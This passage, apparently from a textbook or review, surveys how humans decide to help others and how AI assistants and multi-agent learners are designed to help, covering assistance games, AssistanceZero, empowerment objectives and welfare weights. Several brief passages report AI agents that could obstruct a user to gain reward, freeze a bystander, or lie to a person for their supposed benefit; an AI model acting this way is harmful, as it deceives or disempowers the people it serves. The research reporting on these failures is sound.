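It is harder to say how much of the students' giving comes from goodwill. Suppose we subtract 0.12 from the weight on one's own points and from the penalty for being ahead, and add 0.12 to the other two numbers, so that the weights become 0.56 and 0.17 and both penalties become 0.14. Without the exponents, every pair of payoffs has the same utility as before. For example, (5, 2) is worth 2.72 either way. A student who hardly cares about the other but dislikes being ahead would therefore make the same choices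 as one who cares three times as much and dislikes inequality in either direction. Only the exponents distinguish the two, and they are hard to estimate from payoffs between 1 and 5. The count of 37 ill-willed students depends on the same exponents. Some of those students may also have been punishing a partner, since they could meet the same person again.

Judging by their predictions, the students underestimated one another's generosity. By the same rough calculation, they expected a typical chooser who was ahead to give up only about 0.2 of a point for the other to gain one, and a typical chooser who was behind to want the other to have less. The weight a student put on others' points had almost no correlation (0.03) with the weight that student expected from others, so the students weren't simply assuming that others were like themselves.

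### Weighing costs and benefits

Stanley and colleagues' students played for course credit, so their points had no cash value. In Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025), *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, each point was worth a Swiss franc. Two players earned between 2 and 10 points by estimating lengths of time. Player A could then take a bonus of 2, 4 or 6 points and leave player B with nothing, or refuse it and leave both with what they had earned. In some trials, taking the bonus destroyed B's points. In others, a lottery had already wiped them out, and A could restore them by refusing the bonus.

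The 70 people who played as A in this experiment gave up the bonus 33% of the time on average, but some never did and some always did. They gave it up more often when B had more to lose and less often when the bonus was larger, as a weighted sum of payoffs predicts. The rate differed by only 2.5 percentage points between cases where taking the bonus meant destroying B's points and cases where it meant failing to restore them, so people responded mainly to the outcomes.

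Outside the laboratory, people rarely have numbers for the costs and benefits of helping. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 short scenes for *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*, such as one in which a shopper can't reach a can of tomato paste that you could easily reach. They asked 215 people how likely they would be to help in 50 of the scenes. Later, 140 of the same people rated 20 scenes each for possible motives, including empathy, guilt, reputation, the hope of getting help in return and what their peers would think they should do.

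The twelve motives in the analysis largely reduced to two factors, which accounted for 87% of the variation in the ratings between scenes. One factor was the helper's own cost. The other combined the remaining eleven motives, and the researchers called it benefit. Of seven models of the decision to help, the best was

$$U = -w \times \text{cost} + (1-w) \times \text{benefit} + b$$

where b is a person's general inclination to help and w is the importance of cost relative to benefit. Cost and benefit run from 0 to 1. For example, someone with a w of 0.5 and a b of 0.2 who faces a cost of 0.7 and a benefit of 0.4 gets −0.35 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.05, so they are slightly more likely to help than not, even though the cost is larger than the benefit. Giving cost and benefit separate weights, curving either of them or adding a bonus for urgency did not improve the model enough to justify the extra parameter.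 When the researchers used it to predict answers they had left out of the fitting, the predicted share of people who would help in each scene had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual share.

People said they would help 72% of the time. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average willingness to help was 2.77 in scenes with high benefit and low cost, and 0.03 in scenes with low benefit and high cost. They were most willing to help with heavy belongings and least willing to help with tasks like drafting a letter to the government. But they were only imagining the scenes and didn't have to act on their answers.

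In *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis paired 628 people to play 12 rounds of a farming game in which they had to choose between helping their partner and getting on with their own work. One player in each pair earned points for red vegetables and the other for purple ones. A player's score was the number of vegetables of their colour in the barn multiplied by the energy they had left, and walking used energy. Either player could pick up either colour, so carrying the partner's vegetables to the barn counted as help. The instructions didn't suggest doing this.

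Players helped more when the partner's nearest vegetable was close to them. They also helped more when the colours grew in mixed patches, where helping took only a small detour. Players with a larger backpack than their partner helped more too, perhaps because they could carry an extra vegetable without making another trip.

Osborn Popp and Gureckis had also expected less help in games where each step used twice as much energy, but they found no effect. This result is compatible with the weighted model. Doubling the energy per step doubles both the energy a player uses to help and the energy that the help saves the partner, so the player needs about the same welfare weight as before to choose to help.

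Some of this help could have come from selfish players. Passing a turn used 5 units of energy, whereas walking two squares to a partner's turnip used 2 in the low-cost games. A player with nothing left to harvest could save energy by fetching the turnip, especially if that also ended the round sooner. In a regression, though, players scored on average about 6 points less in games where they helped their partner, and about 30 points more in games where their partner helped them. If these differences are effects of helping, a welfare weight of about 0.2 would be enough to make it worthwhile.

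### Knowing what would help

In the farm game, each player knew which vegetables the other wanted. A helper who doesn't know the recipient's goal has to infer it first, and a wrong inference can hinder the recipient.

Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, studied this with coloured blocks in three rooms. One player, the principal, received a goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other player, the helper, could see the principal's moves but not the goal. On each turn the helper could move a block or pass. Eighty pairs played ten games each, with goals from a list of 48.

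Principals tended to start with moves that revealed more about their goal. Suppose the goal is to get the blue blocks into room C. The principal could move a blue block there, which is consistent with six of the possible goals, or clear a green block off a blue one, which is consistent with twelve. Both moves bring the goal one step closer, but the helper learns more from the first. On average, the principals' useful first moves ruled out more goals than useful moves picked at random.

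Helpers were cautious at first, passing on more than 40% of their first turns, but they passed less and made more useful moves as the game went on. Kumar and Steyvers' basic model doesn't predict this. In that model, the helper works out how likely each goal is and scores every move at 1 if it brings the goal closer, 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if it sets the principal back. Suppose a move has a 70% chance of being useful and a 30% chance of being harmful. Its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while passing scores 0, so the helper in the model favours making the move.

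A second model fits first turns better because its helper is more likely to pass when the two most likely goals are close in probability. This rule describes the caution without explaining it. The principal's next move will provide evidence whether or not the helper passes, so waiting for more evidence is not enough reason to pass. Passing makes sense if moving a block takes effort, if a harmful move bothers the helper more than a useful one pleases them, or if the helper isn't sure which goals are possible. Kumar and Steyvers mention the last possibility.

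The experiment can't show why people want to help, because the instructions encouraged players to cooperate and split the work. It does show that adults who have agreed to help may still do nothing at first. An observer who wrongly assumed these adults knew the goal would underestimate how much they cared. The three-year-olds who often moved the less useful rock had a different difficulty, since they did know what the kobo wanted.

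### Reciprocity and example

Players on the farm were more likely to help if their partner had helped on the previous turn (odds ratio 1.35), or had helped more often over the whole session. If a welfare weight were a fixed trait, it wouldn't depend on what the partner had just done. Osborn Popp and Gureckis compared the players with simulated farmers who always took the nearest vegetable, whatever its colour. The simulated farmers didn't respond as strongly to a partner's help, so the layout of the farm probably doesn't explain the players' response.

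One explanation is that people care more about someone who has been kind to them, and another is that they are trading favours. If a player gives up 6 points to help and gains 30 when helped, even a selfish player benefits from helping whenever it raises the chance of getting help in return by more than about a fifth. The pairs played 12 rounds together, which left plenty of time for favours to be returned. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by looking at whether players still help in a round they both know is the last.

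People also respond to the behaviour of strangers they will never meet. Lugrin and colleagues measured how often 358 people gave up the bonus before and after learning about an earlier group. Some saw what the earlier group had chosen, and others saw how appropriate that group had judged the choices. The feedback was real, but the researchers selected it to be unusually generous or selfish.

| What people learned about others | Change in how often they gave up the bonus (percentage points) |
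|---|---|
| Most chose generously | +6.5 |
| They judged selfishness strictly | +5.4 |
| They judged selfishness leniently | −2.8 |
| Most chose selfishly | −10.7 |

The people who had been most concerned to avoid harming the other player changed most after seeing selfish choices, with a drop of 19 points. They had the most room to fall, so this may not mean that they were more easily influenced. People who had almost never given up the bonus didn't change significantly under any condition. A modeller can describe this by letting the weights vary with what people have seen, but weights fitted in one setting may then predict behaviour poorly in another.

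### One act, several motives

Lugrin and colleagues' best model has more than one way to produce a generous choice. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the points the two players have earned and let $B$ be the bonus. Leaving out an adjustment for whether A destroys B's points or fails to restore them, the amount by which A prefers to give up the bonus is

$$\Delta U = k + \gamma\left[\mu \min(p_A, p_B) + (1-\mu)(p_B - B)\right] - (1-\gamma)B$$

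Here k is a general leaning towards generosity, whatever the stakes, and γ is the importance of good outcomes for both players relative to A's own gain. μ sets how that concern is divided between the worse-off player and the total. If k and μ are both zero, the formula reduces to $\gamma p_B - B$, which puts a single welfare weight of γ on the other player's points. In the full model, people can depart from a single weight if they are generous out of habit or care especially about not leaving someone with little.

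The researchers sorted their participants by these numbers into four types. About 20% were selfish in almost every situation. Another 25% leaned towards generosity but took the bonus when it was large, 39% mainly wanted a high total and 16% mainly wanted to avoid harm. Suppose a cost-sensitive person has k = 3, γ = 0.2 and μ = 0. Let the other two have k = 0 and γ = 0.8, with μ = 0 for the one who cares about the total and μ = 1 for the one who wants to avoid harm. If player A has earned 6 points, their preferences for giving up the bonus are as follows:

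| Situation | Cost-sensitive | Cares about the total | Avoids harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has 6 points, the bonus is 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| B has 10 points, the bonus is 6 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| B has 4 points, the bonus is 6 | −2.2 | −2.8 | 2.0 |

All three would probably give up a bonus of 2, so we learn little from that choice about why they made it. We can tell them apart by varying the stakes. But k could reflect a moral rule, a warm glow or a wish to think well of oneself, and we couldn't tell which even from a complete set of choices. The researchers kept players anonymous and paired them at random, so reputation and the hope of repayment are unlikely explanations.

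Some evidence suggests that the fitted numbers reflect lasting features of a person. Participants of the selfish type scored higher on questionnaires about manipulativeness and psychopathic traits, and lower on empathic concern. After learning about other people's choices or judgements, 73% of participants were still classified as the same type as before.

The types don't seem to come from different ideas about what is acceptable. Lugrin and colleagues also asked people to rate how appropriate the choices were. Nearly everyone rated taking the bonus as inappropriate, and the four types gave similar ratings. In one experiment with 72 people, how harshly someone rated selfish choices did not correlate significantly with how often they made them. In the larger group of 358, the correlation was modest, at −0.36. People were paid for matching the most common rating, so the ratings measure what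 they thought others would approve of, and their private convictions may have differed more.

The everyday scenes also leave the helper's motives unclear. Wu, Song and colleagues' benefit factor combines the good done to the recipient with the helper's better mood, reputation and relief from guilt. Scenes that scored high on one of these tended to score high on the others, so the model's weight on benefit isn't a welfare weight, and an egoist and an altruist could have the same one. Having each person rate all the motives for a scene together may have strengthened this correlation. The researchers also used average ratings of cost and benefit, so someone with a high w may care more about cost or just expect helping to be harder than others do.

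When each predictor was considered separately, the best predictor of willingness to help was whether people thought their peers would expect it, and the weakest was how badly the recipient would fare without help. If people cared only about the recipient, we would expect the reverse. Many people also added their own reasons for holding back, such as doubts about whether they were capable or whether helping might make things worse, but someone who cared only about the recipient could have the same doubts.

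Wu, Song and colleagues also gave participants a standard test of social value orientation, which measures how people divide money between themselves and someone else. If each person had a single welfare weight for all kinds of help, their scores should have predicted their willingness to help in the scenes. The scores had no significant correlation with it, while empathic concern had a correlation of 0.48. The researchers suggest that the test involves sharing one resource, whereas everyday help often exchanges one kind of thing for another, such as the helper's effort for the recipient's safety.

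## How does an artificial helper plan when it is unsure what the other wants?

The helper at the boulder knew where the recipient was going. Suppose it now sees only a 60% chance that the goal lies beyond the boulder. If it does, moving the boulder saves the recipient 4, as before. If the recipient is heading somewhere else, moving it makes no difference. The helper puts a weight of 1 on the recipient's utility and still loses 2 by moving the boulder. It has three options:

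- It can move the boulder at once, which is worth 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4.
- It can watch for one step and then move the boulder if the recipient needs it. The recipient's first step reveals the goal, but it also starts the recipient on the long way round, so help now saves only 3. Watching is worth 0.6 × (3 − 2) = 0.6.
- It can walk away, which is worth 0.

Watching is best because it spares the helper a useless effort 40% of the time. If the helper's confidence is p, acting at once is worth 4p − 2 and watching is worth p, so acting is better when p is above two thirds. If the helper could not watch, it would act whenever p was above one half.

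The helper needs more confidence if a wrong guess does harm. Suppose the only place it can roll the boulder is into the path to the other goal, which would leave a recipient going that way 3 worse off. Acting at once is then worth 7p − 5, which is better than watching only when p is above five sixths.

The helper could also ask what the other wants. An honest answer before the first step would let the helper save the full 4 when the boulder matters and do nothing otherwise. That is worth 0.6 × (4 − 2) = 1.2, minus the trouble of asking and answering, so asking is better than watching if that trouble is less than 0.6.

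### A shared reward that only one side knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed giving a robot the fixed aim of maximising a person's reward, which it gets better at by learning what the person wants. The paper contrasted this with a robot that infers the person's reward function by inverse planning and adopts it as its own. After watching someone drink coffee every morning, such a robot would want coffee for itself.

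Their model is now usually called an assistance game. At the start, a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants, is drawn at random from a distribution that both the person and the robot know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both see the state of the world and act, and both receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a_H$, the robot's action $a_R$ and θ.

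This reward has no separate term for teaching, asking or waiting. These behaviours emerge because a robot that knows more about θ can get more reward for both players. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts with no idea of θ's value. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples.

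- If the person makes two staples, these are worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
- If the person makes one of each, these are worth 1. The robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

The person gives up 0.02 to show the robot that the preference is weak, and both gain about 4. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot's learning would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

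Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who shows a robot round a map with two rewarding areas. A demonstrator who only wanted to collect as much reward as possible went straight to the better area and stayed there. One who planned for the robot's learning visited both, and the robot performed better afterwards. The robot did best when it expected the demonstrator to make some mistakes. A robot that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions for which the same path is best.

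The robot in an assistance game shares the person's whole reward and has no payoff of its own, so its effort matters only if the person minds it, for instance because they pay for the electricity. A helper that puts a welfare weight on the person's reward also counts its own effort. In the boulder example, a helper with a weight of 0.7 acts at once only if it is at least 74% confident, while one with a weight of 2 needs to be only 50% confident. If the effort didn't matter to anyone, the helper would act at any level of confidence, unless a wrong guess could hurt the recipient.

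A partial weight also gives the recipient a reason to exaggerate. A helper with a weight of 0.4 won't move the boulder to save the recipient 4, but it will if the recipient can convince it that the saving is 6. In an assistance game, exaggerating would only make the robot waste things the person values.

### Taking a hint

The best joint plan assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the person learns θ, which real users and robots rarely do. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced this assumption with a model of how people teach. The person chooses actions by a softmax rule, taking into account what the robot will learn from each one. The robot interprets each action assuming that the person chose it this way.

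In one cooking game, a person wants soup but the robot believes the goal is salad, which, unlike soup, needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal-minded robot, which assumes that people act as if it already knew their goal, doesn't infer from this that the person wants soup. The robot in the new model reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now. With four possible recipes and a fairly consistent simulated person, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time with the new model, compared with 46% with the literal-minded robot. When the person chose more erratically, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

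A literal-minded robot can also be impossible to correct. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. One possible target needs a block at the side next. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the first target, and the robot gives it a probability of only 0.25. The person puts a block at the side. The robot thinks that someone building the second target would do this half the time, so its probability for the first target rises from b to

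$$\frac{2b}{1+b} = \frac{0.5}{1.25} = 0.4$$

This is still below one half, so the robot puts a block on top and completes the wrong structure. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have completed the same wrong structure by adding one at the side.

A robot that assumes the person has foresight avoids this. It reasons that someone who wanted the second target would have put the block on top, since that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first target. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game when it gives each goal a distinct action. The reasoning can go wrong if the person isn't trying to teach. For example, someone who wants the second target but absent-mindedly starts at the side will get the wrong structure. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, and so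 gives them more control.

### How large a game can a helper solve?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a planner can find the best joint plan by solving a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see part of the state and has to act on a belief about it. The robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ. But POMDPs are hard to solve, and for years researchers studied assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals.

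Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a world based on the video game Minecraft, an assistant that can't see the plan helps a player build a house. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block. A standard learning method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and it learned to avoid guessing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting by using a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next move, then planning from those predictions with a search method adapted from the Go-playing program AlphaZero.

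With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero could dig foundations while it still had little information about the plan, and when a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

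Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, which made learning slightly easier. They warn that such an assistant could have a reason to stop the player from building, so that it can place the blocks instead. The agent that wanted a warm glow from moving boulders had a similar reason to keep passers-by away.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds. In each round, the person sees what they currently want and acts, then the assistant sees only the action and responds. Even with only ten possible wants and ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The paper gives the first efficient learning rules with a guarantee that, in the long run, the pair's reward will be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best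 fixed pair of policies would have achieved. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless there are fast randomised methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

This limit applies to the worst case, and many games are easier. The guarantee holds only if the person follows a prescribed learning rule, which few users would do. It also holds only if earlier rounds don't influence what the person wants later, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes people's tastes.

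For assistants that use language, the practical problem is often whether to ask a question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built one that keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user means. Before each turn, it considers possible answers to the questions it could ask, estimates how much they would improve its actions, and subtracts a penalty for asking and answering.

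Whether an assistant should ask what a request means before replying depends on whether the user can correct a mistake. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure what the request means, a good answer is worth 10, and the user loses 1 by answering a question or by correcting a bad reply. If the first reply is final, replying at once is worth 6 on average and asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct the reply, replying at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

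In tests on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method was the only one that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. In simulated kitchens where users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, their assistant satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specially for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. All the users were simulated. The assistant also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a question that is useful only because of the next one.

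Ordinary language models rarely ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they can recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it, yet usually answer one interpretation without saying so. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that several reasoning models, most of them small, asked even less when they had more time to think. The models seemed to use the extra time to improve their answer to the question they had assumed.

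### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistance game assumes there is some θ to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if a person's values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, the "true utility function" does not exist. A less radical worry is that people's goals change faster than a helper can learn them.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) trains helpers to maximise the number of states that another agent, the leader, can reach within n steps, without trying to infer the leader's goal. This is a sensible guess at what will help, because having more options is useful for most goals. When there are too many states to count, the helper can instead use the entropy of the leader's future state, which is high when the leader could end up in many different states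 with similar probability. The version that needs the least computation looks one step ahead and uses the entropy of the leader's next action.

In one small maze, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, letting the leader walk through to an apple. In a foraging game where two agents have to pick each apple together, it did about as well as a helper trained on the leader's actual reward. It did better than a helper trained that way in a game of tag, probably because the leader's options change at every moment, while its reward changes only when someone catches it.

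The method failed in a maze where the apple was in a dead end. A dead end offers few options, so a helper that looked only a short way ahead stood at the entrance and kept the leader out. Helpers with a longer horizon stayed out of the way. The one-step version is also flawed because it measures choice by the entropy of the leader's next action. That entropy is almost zero when the leader is about to eat the only apple, since it has one obvious move, and higher when the leader is hesitating between two apples.

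Researchers have also used a related quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence where it ends up. Suppose a person chooses at random between four moves that lead to four different squares. Their actions then carry 2 bits of information about their next position. This falls to 1.5 bits if boxes block two of the moves, so that both leave the person where they are, and to zero if somebody freezes the person.

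*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The assistant completes the longest stretch of text that a language model can predict confidently, and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. This could work badly for an unusual programmer, since the text a model can predict confidently is roughly what most people would write. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures people's power by their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals.

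An assistant that gives one person more options can leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with boxes and walls. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and serve it. They counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that moved at random.

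| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout the bystander began behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user had no reason to go to that corner. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment maximiser already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

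Adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective, with equal weights, increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander. It made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned less, and the researchers know of no correct way to set the two weights.

### Leaving things in order for whoever comes next

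A helper can also allow for many possible recipients without singling one out. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent a task of its own and a set of value functions for whoever might act after it, each with a probability. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here γ is the discount factor and α₂ is a "caring coefficient", which works like a welfare weight. A separate coefficient, α₁, multiplies the agent's reward for its own task. In simulations of a workshop, the agent's behaviour ranged from selfish to selfless depending on the two coefficients.

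Instead of averaging the value functions, the agent can look at the worst case, or it can avoid harm by capping each V(s′) at its starting level. Suppose a robot has finished with a shared ladder, and the next person is equally likely to want to pick apples or to paint the shed. The numbers below show how well that person would do with each goal.

| What the robot does | Apple picker | Painter | Average | Worst case | Avoiding harm |
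|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything as it was | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Carries the ladder to the orchard | 12 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Tidies the path to the ladder | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

A robot that uses the average carries the ladder to the orchard, and one that uses the worst case tidies the path. The harm-avoiding robot gains nothing by tidying, so it leaves everything alone if tidying takes any effort.

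Each version can fail. The extra reward comes only at the end, so an agent that expects it to be negative may never finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the agent gets a negative reward at every step, doesn't discount future rewards and always has some way to finish. The harm-avoiding agent can do damage and then just enough good to make up for it. If the value function adds up several people's welfare, the agent may harm one person and make up for it by benefiting another.

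Another version, meant to protect whoever is worst off, multiplies each person's expected value by the agent's caring coefficient for that person and takes the smallest product. With coefficients of 1 and expected values of 4 and 6, the agent attends to the first person. If it cares twice as much about that person, the products are 8 and 6, and it attends to the second. So when the values are positive, a larger coefficient can make the agent neglect the person it is supposed to care about more.

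### When the recipient is mistaken

A recipient may know what it wants but be wrong about how to get it. In *Towards Empathetic Planning* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2019), Alice walks to work because her fear of crowds keeps her off buses. An assistant that only minimised travel time would send her on a crowded bus, a plan she couldn't carry out. One that planned only with her beliefs would tell her to walk. The empathetic assistant tells her about an empty bus on a similar route, which she has never heard of or believes is always crowded.

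Shvo and McIlraith require that the assistant be able to use its model of Alice to reproduce the best plans she could find by herself. It then plans for her goal using its own knowledge too, so its plan is at least as good for her as any of hers. This guarantee depends on the model being accurate. For example, if the assistant doesn't know about Alice's fear, it will recommend the crowded bus.

The helper has to use two sets of beliefs for different purposes. *Individual vs. Joint Perception*, which models pointing as a way to help, predicts the recipient's action from the recipient's beliefs and judges the outcome by the helper's. Writing b for beliefs and a for the recipient's actions, the value of the recipient's beliefs is

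$$U(b_{\text{recipient}}) = \sum_a P(a \mid b_{\text{recipient}})\; EU(a \mid b_{\text{helper}})$$

where EU is the expected utility of the action. The value of pointing is the increase it brings in this number.

Suppose a recipient believes a bridge is sound, and values crossing it at 8 and going round at 4. The helper knows that the bridge is broken and that trying to cross is worth −5. Without help, the recipient would try to cross 90% of the time, so the helper calculates an expected value of 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 4 = −4.1. If the helper points to a crack and the chance of trying to cross drops to 10%, the expected value rises to 3.1. A helper that judged the outcomes by the recipient's mistaken beliefs would think that pointing had reduced the expected value from 7.6 to 4.4.

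Pointing can help even when it shows the recipient nothing new. In a simulated hunt, a guide who knew where a monster was could only point to a smell that the hunter had already noticed. Hunters that took into account why the guide was pointing did better than those that ignored the pointing or counted the smell twice. The advantage disappeared when the penalty for moving was very small, because hunters explored anyway, and when it was very large, because they shot without exploring.

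The formula does not specify whose utility function the helper should use. The pointing model uses the helper's, assuming that it matches the recipient's physical wellbeing. The same paper describes a friend who is excited about singing in a talent show but sings badly, and counts talking him out of it as this kind of help. Telling him the truth serves his own goal if he wants applause and wrongly expects it, but talking him out of singing overrides his preference if he would enjoy it however the audience reacted.

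One test is to ask what the recipient would choose if they knew the facts. Someone who learned that the bridge was broken would go round. The paper mentions studies in which children, asked for the wrong tool, handed over the one the other person needed, which also passes the test. Children also refused chocolate to a child whom it would make sick, and gave fruit snacks instead. This may not pass, because the other child might have wanted the chocolate anyway. Alice's case is difficult because her fear could be a mistaken belief about what would happen on a crowded bus or part of what she wants to avoid. An assistant that tells her about the empty bus doesn't have to settle this, because she can still choose to walk.

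Telling the recipient something also protects them from the helper's mistakes. If the helper blocks the bridge, the recipient can't cross it even if they have brought a rope.

An objective that values beliefs only for the actions they lead to gives the helper a reason to lie. Suppose a bridge is sound but slow, so that crossing it is worth 3 to the recipient and going round is worth 4. A recipient who knows this and follows the softmax rule with β = 1 goes round 73% of the time, for an average of 3.73. If the helper says that the bridge is broken, the recipient almost always goes round and gets 4. Shvo and McIlraith say that an assistive agent should not use deception or manipulation to serve its own interests. That rule does not cover this lie, which serves the recipient's interests, so a designer who wants to prevent it has to forbid lying separately or give honesty a value of its own.

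## What happens when artificial agents weigh each other's payoffs?

Unlike the robot in an assistance game, many artificial agents have payoffs of their own. Delivery robots that share a corridor have separate jobs, and trading programs work for separate owners. A designer can give such agents a welfare weight on one another's payoffs, and a prisoner's dilemma shows how large that weight must be for the agents to cooperate.

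### The threshold

In the version used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose each player maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's.

| Weight w | Other cooperates: cooperate or defect | Other defects: cooperate or defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 or 4.25 | 2 or 2.5 |
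| 0.75 | 5.25 or 4.75 | 4 or 3.5 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If both players give the other's payoff a weight of w, each does better by cooperating when 2w is greater than 1, or w is greater than one half. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium. When w is less than one half, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The two friends in the earlier example, whose game Ray and Vohra's efficiency theorem does not cover, defected because their weight of 0.25 was below this threshold.

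Both agents must give weight to the other's payoff for both to cooperate. If one agent gives it a weight of 0.75 and the other is selfish, the first cooperates and gets a payoff of 1 for itself, while the second defects and gets 4.

In most prisoner's dilemmas the threshold depends on what the other player does. Let T be the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's payoff. Cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator if

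$$w > \frac{T-R}{R-S}$$

and the best reply to a defector if

$$w > \frac{P-S}{T-P}$$

With the common textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these thresholds are two thirds and one quarter. At a weight of one half, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, so one gets 5 and the other gets 0 even though both give the other's payoff the same weight.

### Agents that learn with a weight

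An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to find the equilibrium by trying actions and repeating those that raised its reward. This is harder when cooperation takes many steps, as in cleaning a river so that apples will grow for everyone.

Researchers built the basic designs for these agents between 2018 and 2020. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making a single agent count its partners' rewards as well as its own could help a group reach the better outcome in stag hunts. Hughes and colleagues added Fehr and Schmidt's inequality penalties to agents' rewards and got more cooperation in games with a river to clean or an orchard to share. McKee and colleagues gave agents different social value orientations, or balances between their own reward and others', and found that mixed populations learned policies that worked in a wider range of situations.

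Newer work changes what goes into the reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2026) combines concern for others with concern for fairness. The simple weighted sum requires agents to observe one another's rewards, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) deals with agents that can't.

Designers usually set the weight by hand. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead estimated it from data on 40 participants in a brain-imaging study of responsibility. They calculated a guilt weight of 1.118 from how the participants' happiness changed after different kinds of bad outcome. They then trained pairs of agents on a lottery task with this weight, a uniform constant, a coefficient of 1 or no guilt. Over 1,000 test episodes per setting, the agents with the human weight came closest to how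 often people chose the safe option in the social condition. However, the effect behind the estimate was small, and a weight based on happiness may not be the right size for a reward measured in points.

### Hamilton's rule for robots

The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma has the same form as a rule from biology. In the 1960s, W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative:

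$$r \times B > C$$

Here B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness. Suppose a lioness can save her sister's starving cub at a cost of a quarter of a cub of her own. With a relatedness of one half, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.25, so the rule favours helping. In the prisoner's dilemma above, B is 2, C is 1, and w replaces r.

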